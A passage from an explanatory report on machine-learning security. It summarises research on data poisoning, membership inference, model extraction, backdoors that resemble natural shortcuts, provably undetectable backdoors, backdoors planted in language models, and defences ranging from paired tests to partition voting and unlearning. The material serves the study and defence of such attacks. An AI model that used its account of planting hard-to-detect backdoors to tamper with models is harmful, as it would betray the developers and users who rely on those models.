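The attacker must already know the record, or one that looks similar, and can learn only whether it was in the data. To find the secret number, the attacker must know what form the secret takes. Tramèr and colleagues also did not try to hide the poison, so a developer who checked labels might notice it. Eight copies are only 0.03 per cent of the 25,000 pictures each network trained on, but the researchers attacked 250 pictures at once. With up to 4,000 mislabelled copies in total, the network's accuracy fell from 92 to 88 per cent. A test with 50 targets gave similar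 results.

In another version, the attacker supplied half of the training data and gave all of it the same label. This raised the share of everyone else's records that could be correctly identified as training data from 9 to 16 per cent, with one false identification per 1,000 non-members. The test represents two organisations, such as hospitals, that train a model together and use cryptography to hide their records from each other. Even cryptography that works perfectly can fail to prevent this leak, because each organisation chooses what data it contributes.

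These attacks damage integrity as well as confidentiality. The poisoned network no longer recognised the ship with any confidence, so the attacker obtained the secret by making the model wrong about that picture. Wang and Luan mark poisoning as an attack on integrity only, because their classification lists the usual target of an attack rather than everything it can do. They acknowledge that poisoning can also strengthen membership inference.

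### What a search for biases reveals

An attacker who looks for a useful bias also sends queries and studies the answers, but learns how much a cue changes the output on average. The spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiment could discover which words made a filter more likely to accept a message, but not whose mail had contained those words. To find out whether one person's message was in the training data, they would need to know how the filter would have scored it if it had been left out. Tramèr and colleagues made this kind of estimate without poisoning by training 128 similar models of their own, with each record in question included in the training data of half of them.

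A model's bias can be a clue to what its training data contained. If a bird classifier responds strongly to one photographer's signature, the training data probably included that photographer's pictures. Vassilev and colleagues call learning such general facts about training data "property inference" and count it as a compromise of privacy. These clues can mislead, though, and the Cylance researchers' guess about the source of the bias they found may well have been wrong.

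An attacker who collects enough answers to queries can also train a copy of the model, a technique called model extraction. This violates the confidentiality of a model its owner may want to keep secret, even if the attacker never uses the copy. Attackers often want a copy so that they can search for weaknesses without sending suspicious queries, and the researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email protection trained one for this purpose. The Cylance researchers didn't need a copy because they could read the model inside the installed product. In both cases, the loss of confidentiality made the later attack on integrity easier.

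Model owners can use poisoning to defend against copying. Wang and Luan describe a method in which the owner slightly alters the model's answers so that any copy trained on them learns a backdoor, while ordinary users notice no loss of accuracy.

### Whether unfairness is a security violation

Suppose a face matcher has a higher false match rate for Black women than for white men. If the gap came from unbalanced training data and nobody has exploited it, Vassilev and colleagues would not count it as a security violation, because their definition of an integrity violation requires deliberate interference. If an impostor uses the gap to choose which stolen passport to present, the same flaw becomes part of an attack. If somebody poisoned the training data to create the gap, the model was compromised before any impostor exploited it.

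Many people would find this unsatisfying, since a traveller whom the system mistakes for someone else suffers the same harm in all three cases. A developer who promised equal treatment has also failed to meet the system's stated objective, with or without an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that machine-learning research on robustness covers unwanted changes in output whether or not an attacker causes them.

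There is still a good reason to distinguish unfairness from security breaches. If every unfair model counted as a breach, the term would no longer indicate whether an attacker exists, and discrimination is a serious wrong even when it isn't a breach. A sensible compromise is to treat an unfair gap as a vulnerability whenever someone could profit from it. This would include the face matcher, where the gap helps impostors, but not a model that gives one group slightly worse film recommendations, unless someone found a way to gain from that.

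Unfairness can also be a loss of availability for one group. If poisoning makes a system reject most qualified applicants from a small group, those people no longer have a usable service, although the average user notices nothing. If an attacker makes an agency's model look unfair and the agency withdraws it, everyone could lose access.

EU law treats bias mainly as a matter of health, safety and fundamental rights. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows more organisations to use sensitive personal data, such as information about ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and under strict safeguards. This creates some risk to confidentiality, because an organisation that collects such data to measure unfairness has more confidential information to protect.

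### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets security requirements for high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An ordinary spam filter or shopping assistant would not normally qualify. *Article 15* of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions. The poisoned malware detectors showed that a model can have good overall accuracy and still contain a backdoor.

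The article deals with faults and attacks separately. Its fourth paragraph covers errors and inconsistencies, and suggests measures such as backup systems. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A similar feedback loop occurs when malware evades a detector and then enters the training data as a harmless file.

The fifth paragraph requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

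- data poisoning, meaning manipulation of the training data
- model poisoning, meaning manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err, which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion
- attacks on confidentiality
- model flaws

Poisoning and backdoors fall under the first two items. An attack that exploits a deployed model's bias fits the third if the attacker edits an input. It fits less well if the attacker only selects an input, such as a passport from a group with a high false match rate, because nobody designed that input to cause an error. The article also mentions model flaws, which may cover this case, but it does not define the term.

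A false passage in a document store is also hard to classify. It is neither training data nor a pre-trained component, although one could call it an input designed to cause a mistake. A recital to the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, groups attacks by what they exploit. Its example for training data is data poisoning, and its examples for trained models are adversarial attacks and membership inference. It also mentions weaknesses in a system's other digital assets, which seem to include a document store.

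The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also ambiguous. A job applicant has permission to submit a résumé, but presumably not to distort the ranking with an invented credential. Even so, a provider who ignored such cues would have trouble showing that the system was suitably accurate and robust.

None of these requirements applies yet, because Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the Act, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly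 afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

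## Telling the two attacks apart, preventing them and repairing the damage

Suppose a developer discovers that a malware detector labels almost any file containing a certain string as safe. The right repair depends on whether the detector learned this from clean or poisoned data, but the detector may behave the same way in both cases.

### Why a planted trigger can look like a natural shortcut

Triggers and natural shortcuts both rely on spurious correlations. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* therefore suggests that methods for finding backdoors may also find shortcuts.

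A model can learn a shortcut from very few examples, as well as from a common pattern such as the water in most waterbird photographs. An exploitable bias can therefore come from as few examples as a poisoner would add. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a handful of training pictures from one class, without changing their correct labels. They used three common image collections with 50,000 or 60,000 training pictures each. They then added the pattern to test pictures and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 10 percentage points.

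One to three altered pictures were enough to raise this count significantly, and accuracy on ordinary test pictures barely changed. A pattern of strong random noise covering the whole picture gave the clearest results, while small patterns in one place generally had less effect. A 10-point rise doesn't always change the model's answer, so this criterion is weaker than the one most backdoor studies use.

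A few training examples can also bias a model by accident. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri describe an earlier case in which a training set contained a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The resulting classifier gave anyone in front of a pink background a higher probability of being Blair. Tracing a bias to a few examples is therefore poor evidence that somebody planted it.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found an even closer resemblance between the two attacks. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large public collection, without changing any labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards "cat". Without any poisoning, a model trained on the original collection tended to answer "tennis ball" when they added a tennis ball to an unrelated picture.

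They conclude that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. This applies to someone who has only the pictures and labels. A developer who kept records can also look up who supplied each picture, which helps because an attacker and an honest photographer may supply the same picture of a cat in a hat.

### Poison that works as a shortcut

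Indiscriminate poisoning can also rely on shortcuts. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that alter every training picture too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model trained on them does badly on unaltered ones. People developed some of these methods to stop companies from training on personal photographs without permission.

The researchers separated the alterations from the pictures and trained a simple linear model to guess each picture's label from the alteration alone. It was right 91.5 to 100 per cent of the time on the training data, depending on the method, compared with 49.9 per cent for the same kind of model on clean pictures. A network trained on the altered pictures can therefore get the labels right without learning what the objects look like. The pictures it is given at deployment lack the alterations, so it has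 learned little that helps it label them.

To check this explanation, they generated artificial alterations designed only to be easy to tell apart by class. These did as much damage as the published attacks. Making them for ImageNet took seconds, while earlier methods took dozens of hours.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker puts the trigger back at deployment to get the wrong answer, whereas these attacks work because the cue the model learned as a shortcut is absent.

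### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are provably hard to detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company could sell customers a service that changes a few insignificant details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model always approves it.

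One way to build such a model uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a hidden check that changes the model's answer when an input contains a valid signature. The bank can test any number of applications, but without the key it has no realistic chance of finding one on which the altered model differs from the original. Even after seeing several inputs that trigger the change, the bank could not make a new one.

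This works for any model, but the guarantee covers only testers who query the model without reading its internals. A second construction withstands a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a method that fits a simple classifier to randomly chosen features. The company follows this method except that it tampers with the random choices. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with a single hidden layer.

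Both results rely on the cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. They also require the attacker to control the training. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted through data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in this sense.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a limit of this kind for attackers who poison labelled data. If a model can learn the hidden rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too complicated for such a defender to learn.

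Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker used 10,000 trigger examples to teach each model to recognise lists of numbers that met a secret condition. When the condition concerned one position in the list, the poisoned models applied it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the condition combined all 16 positions, neither the poisoned models nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

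The proof doesn't make backdoors easy to find, though, because the defender needs the model's weights and a representative set of triggers, which may be available only after an attack. The proof also covers only poisoned data whose labels encode the secret rule, so it doesn't apply to the clean-label attacks that worked on malware detectors.

### Testing a suspected cue

The most direct way to check for a bias is a paired test, in which the tester runs the same inputs with and without the cue. For example, a tester might add a string to 200 malicious files.

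| | Passed with the string | Blocked with the string |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without the string | 8 | 2 |
| Blocked without the string | 38 | 152 |

The detector passed 10 files without the string and 46 with it, so the pass rate rose from 5 to 23 per cent. Only the files whose result changed affect this difference. If $b$ files became passes, $c$ became blocks and $n$ is the total, the difference and its standard error are

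$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is 36/200, or 18 percentage points, and the standard error is 2.9 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval is $d \pm 1.96 \times SE$, which runs from about 12 to 24 points. The string clearly has an effect on files like these. (The attack success rate is 38 of 190, or 20 per cent, if success means turning a blocked file into a passed one.)

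The tester should also add ordinary text of the same length to the same files, because the detector might be responding to any extra text. With a grader, resubmitting the unchanged answers would show how much the scores vary by chance. If the tester tries 1,000 useless cues, about 25 would produce an interval entirely above zero by chance, so the tester needs to check any promising cue on new files.

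A paired test can only find cues that somebody thinks to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and testing them all on a single input at a million per second would take about four years. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that tests of this kind generally need an expert who knows which changes are relevant to the task.

Some programs search for triggers automatically. Kaneko used one called Piccolo to propose likely triggers, then trained a defender's model on the backdoored model's responses to them. When the trigger was one or two strings that had to appear together, this worked as well as knowing the true rule. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten strings most attempts failed. Kaneko also gave the search the attacker's intended response, which a real tester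 may not know.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches a model's internal features for shortcuts, so nobody has to specify a suspected cue in advance. It takes inputs from different classes that the model puts in the same class and looks for features they share. If a model labels both waterbirds and some landbirds "waterbird", the shared feature may be water in the image. The method needs test data in which the shortcut has already caused mistakes, and a rare trigger would probably not appear in such data.

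### Working out where a bias came from

A successful paired test shows that the model responds to a cue but not why. Training records can help if the developer kept each example's source and date. A search for the cue may then show that it came from thousands of unrelated programs over ten years, or from one account in a week. When the cue is hard to recognise, influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, can narrow the search. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to find and remove poisoned training data.

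Testing an earlier version of the model can also help tell the attacks apart. If the string raises the pass rate by 1 point in last year's detector and by 18 points in the current one, something that changed between them is probably the cause. That change could still be legitimate, such as the addition of a large new collection of games. An equally strong effect in both versions doesn't rule out poisoning, because the poison may be older than either.

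Developers can also screen the training data for suspicious examples, or screen the activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. Khaddaj and colleagues list the assumptions about an attack that screening methods and other defences rely on, and how each assumption can fail.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart in the activations | The attacker designs them to blend in |
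| The trigger is small or has a particular form | The trigger is large but looks natural, like a hat |
| Poison makes the model less accurate on clean data | The poison has correct labels |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy, so the model can ignore rare ones | The task depends on rare features |

Their method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and it removes the training examples that share the strongest feature. A feature's strength is the effect of one more training example that has it, $g(k+1) - g(k)$, where $g(k)$ is the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on $k$ other examples that have it. They argue that if a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the weaker one first. This is reasonable for protecting the model, but the method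 may flag clean examples and can't show that there was an attacker.

Several kinds of evidence together can make one explanation more likely than the other.

| Evidence | Suggests an inherited bias | Suggests a planted one |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the examples with the cue | Many unrelated sources over a long period | A few accounts, or a short period |
| Models trained on unrelated data | They respond to the cue too | They do not |
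| Earlier versions | The effect was always there or grew slowly | It appeared after one batch of data |
| Retraining without the suspect examples | The effect remains | The effect disappears |
| The cue itself | It has an ordinary connection with the answer | It is arbitrary and rare elsewhere |
| The attacker's queries | Many failed attempts before the first success | Success at the first attempt |

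None of these is conclusive. Most of them would make the photograph of Tony Blair look planted, and several would fail to expose an attacker who copies a natural combination of features, as Severi and colleagues did. The query record reveals little if the attacker could test a copy of the model privately, as the Cylance researchers could. A company that bought a finished model may have no training records to search. The best evidence is usually a record of who supplied the training examples and how they made them.

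### Protecting a model against misleading inputs

In adversarial training, the developer adds misleading cues to the training examples and keeps the correct labels, so that the cues stop predicting the answer. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $C$ for the cues the developer wants to resist, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; E\left[\max_{c \in C} \text{loss}_\theta(T_c(x), y)\right]$$

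For each example, the developer finds the cue that causes the largest error and trains the model on the example with that cue included. Lowd and Meek did something similar when they retrained their spam filters on padded spam, except that the spammers supplied the cues.

The training protects against the cues in $C$ and perhaps others like them. It also takes more compute, since trying ten cues on each example means running the model about ten times as often. Accuracy can fall if a cue carries some real evidence, as good words do in a spam filter.

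Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the answer that the model gives most often. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of noisy copies get the winning answer, no change to the input smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. For $p = 0.9$ it is 1.28, so with $\sigma = 0.25$ the guarantee covers changes up to 0.32. In a greyscale picture whose pixels run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1, which is already too large.

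The guarantee therefore helps against tiny changes spread over a picture but does little against 60 kilobytes of added strings. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the model less accurate, and each answer requires running the model many times. Smoothing can also disable some of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, but only if the defender knows how large a change the attacker will make. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that requires a larger change.

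Two simpler measures help against rare shortcuts, whether or not anyone planted them. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri found that adding noise to the training pictures weakened the link between their pattern and the class, and so did penalising large weights, as Lowd and Meek did in their spam filter.

### Protecting the training data

Provenance checks record where each training example came from, which makes poison easier to trace later. Hashes, the remedy for pictures replaced on expired domains, show whether a file has changed since the developer approved it, but not whether the original was already poisoned.

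A customer who buys a trained model has to check more than the data. In the construction that withstands inspection of the weights, the company uses the correct data and training method and cheats only in the random choices. The customer could supply the random numbers and ask for a mathematical proof that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and that the approach suits a company hired only for its computing power. It is much harder to apply when the company also chooses how to train the model.

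Partition voting limits the damage from poisoned examples that get into the training set. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into separate parts, train one model on each part and take a vote among the models' predictions. A hash of each example determines which part it joins, so inserting an example does not move any of the others and affects only one model.

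Suppose 250 models vote on a file, with 160 saying "malicious" and 90 "harmless". At worst, a poisoned example makes one model switch sides, which takes a vote from the winner, gives it to the runner-up and shrinks the margin of 70 by two. After 34 poisoned examples the vote could be 126 to 124, and the answer stands. A 35th could make it 125 to 125. In general, the vote is certain to survive

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

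insertions or deletions, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $t$ is 1 if a tie goes to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The result here is 34 or 35. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may join a different part, so the guarantee covers only 17 altered examples.

The guarantee holds however the attacker designs the poison, but each model is trained on very little data. The certificate in the table is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test pictures are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

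| Training pictures | Models | Accuracy | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

With 250 models, each trained on about 200 photographs and alone was right only 35 per cent of the time. A certificate of 5 covers 0.01 per cent of the training set, far below the 1 per cent that many of the backdoor experiments used. Training all 250 models took roughly two and a half hours on one graphics processor, which is manageable, but every later prediction requires running all of them. Splitting a language model's pretraining data this way would leave each model with 0.4 per cent of the text.

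The method works much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn what the pictures look like from the whole collection and use its own part only for the labels. On the same small photographs, 250 models reached 90.3 per cent accuracy with a certificate of 124 changed labels. This could suit a developer who trusts the data but hires outsiders to label it.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several models. If the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, voting with the most data-efficient models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, although that factor could be large.

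Voting does not protect against an inherited bias. If strings from games are common in harmless files throughout the data, all 250 models will learn to treat them as a sign that a file is harmless, and the vote will be wrong by a large margin. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says that the protection extends to backdoors only if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data. The individual votes might still help tell the two attacks apart, since a cue that sways nearly every model must appear in examples throughout the data, while one that sways three models probably came from a few examples.

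Some published defences are also hard to reuse. Sharma and colleagues started with 35 and chose 11 to test in combination, and some came with code that was hard to reproduce or combine with other tools.

### Filtering, rollback and retraining

After an attack succeeds, the developer can change what reaches the model, go back to an earlier model, or try to correct the current one.

| Repair | For an inherited bias | For a poisoned model | Main drawback |
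|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Blocks known cues | Blocks known triggers | The attacker may have others |
| Rollback | Helps only if the older version lacks the bias | Works if a clean version exists | Loses everything learned since |
| Retraining | Repeats the bias unless the data, features or method change | Works if the developer finds enough of the poison | Slow and expensive |
| Unlearning | Usually has no particular examples to remove | Unreliable | Hard to verify |

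A filter is the fastest of these and works even if the developer doesn't know where the bias came from. Cylance's patch combined filtering with a change to the features. A check on outputs, such as the medical knowledge graph, can catch errors even when nobody knows which cue causes them. Filtering is weakest against a backdoor whose trigger is a general rule, such as a style of writing, because the attacker can keep producing new inputs that fit the rule.

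Rollback works well for systems that update often, such as spam filters, because the developer loses little by returning to last week's version. For a large language model, the last version without the poison may be a year old, or every version may contain it.

Retraining without the poison is the standard remedy, but it requires finding nearly all the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which attackers manipulated 1 per cent of the training data, and retraining failed even when the developer had removed 80 per cent of the manipulated examples. In a training set of 50,000, the remaining fifth would be 100 examples, and a network can learn a rare pattern from few examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the new model learns the trigger again from the overlooked poison.

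An inherited bias needs a different kind of retraining. Zheng and colleagues retrain only the last layer of the network, penalising it for relying on the shortcuts their method has found. This takes little compute because the other layers don't change. Model merging also takes little compute and can remedy a grader's backdoor, but it remains unproven against ordinary biases.

### Unlearning poisoned examples

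Unlearning is meant to produce the model that retraining without the unwanted examples would have produced, but with less computation. Researchers developed it largely because privacy law can entitle people to have their data deleted. A typical method adjusts the finished model's weights to reduce the influence of the unwanted examples while keeping the model accurate on the rest.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave the methods every poisoned example, which a real developer would rarely have, and a fairly large computing budget. The attacks included indiscriminate poisoning, targeted poisoning of images and a backdoor in a language model that classified text as positive or negative. No method removed the effects of all the attacks, and a method's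 success depended on the task.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a more sensitive test. They added random noise to some training examples, kept a record of it, and later checked whether the model's response to small changes in those examples still matched the noise. If unlearning had worked perfectly, the match would be no better than with noise the model had never seen. This poison barely reduces accuracy, so a developer who checked only performance would miss it. They conclude that the unlearning methods offer limited benefit over retraining.

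Unlearning can work even when the developer knows only some of the poisoned examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* also reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a simple backdoor when only 10 per cent of them were known. The method weakens the weights that matter much more to those known examples than to the rest of the data. If all the poison relies on the same weights, a small sample is enough to find them, and the poison left in the data does no harm because the model does not train on it again. Schoepf and Foster's improved version cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent.

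Work from 2025 and 2026 adds detail to the earlier findings without overturning them. *MUBox* (2025) again assumed that the developer had found all the poison, and its results varied greatly with the type of attack and the setting. One method, for example, kept the model accurate with 2,500 wrongly labelled pictures but not with 5,000. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) did not involve poison, but it found that slightly altered inputs could reveal a difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one. A developer who has unlearned some poison should therefore repeat the paired test with the trigger, if it is known, before putting the model back into service.

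Users can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for some problems where the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and the user wants the answer for 5 but suspects that 5 is a trigger. The user picks a random number, say 12, and asks the model about 17 (5 + 12) and 12. The correct answers are 51 and 36, and the difference, 15, is the answer for 5. The model never receives the trigger, and if it is wrong on only a few inputs, it will probably answer both random questions correctly.

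This works even against undetectable backdoors, and the user doesn't need the model's weights. But the correct answers must follow a suitable mathematical pattern, and nobody knows of one that links a program's bytes to whether it is malicious.
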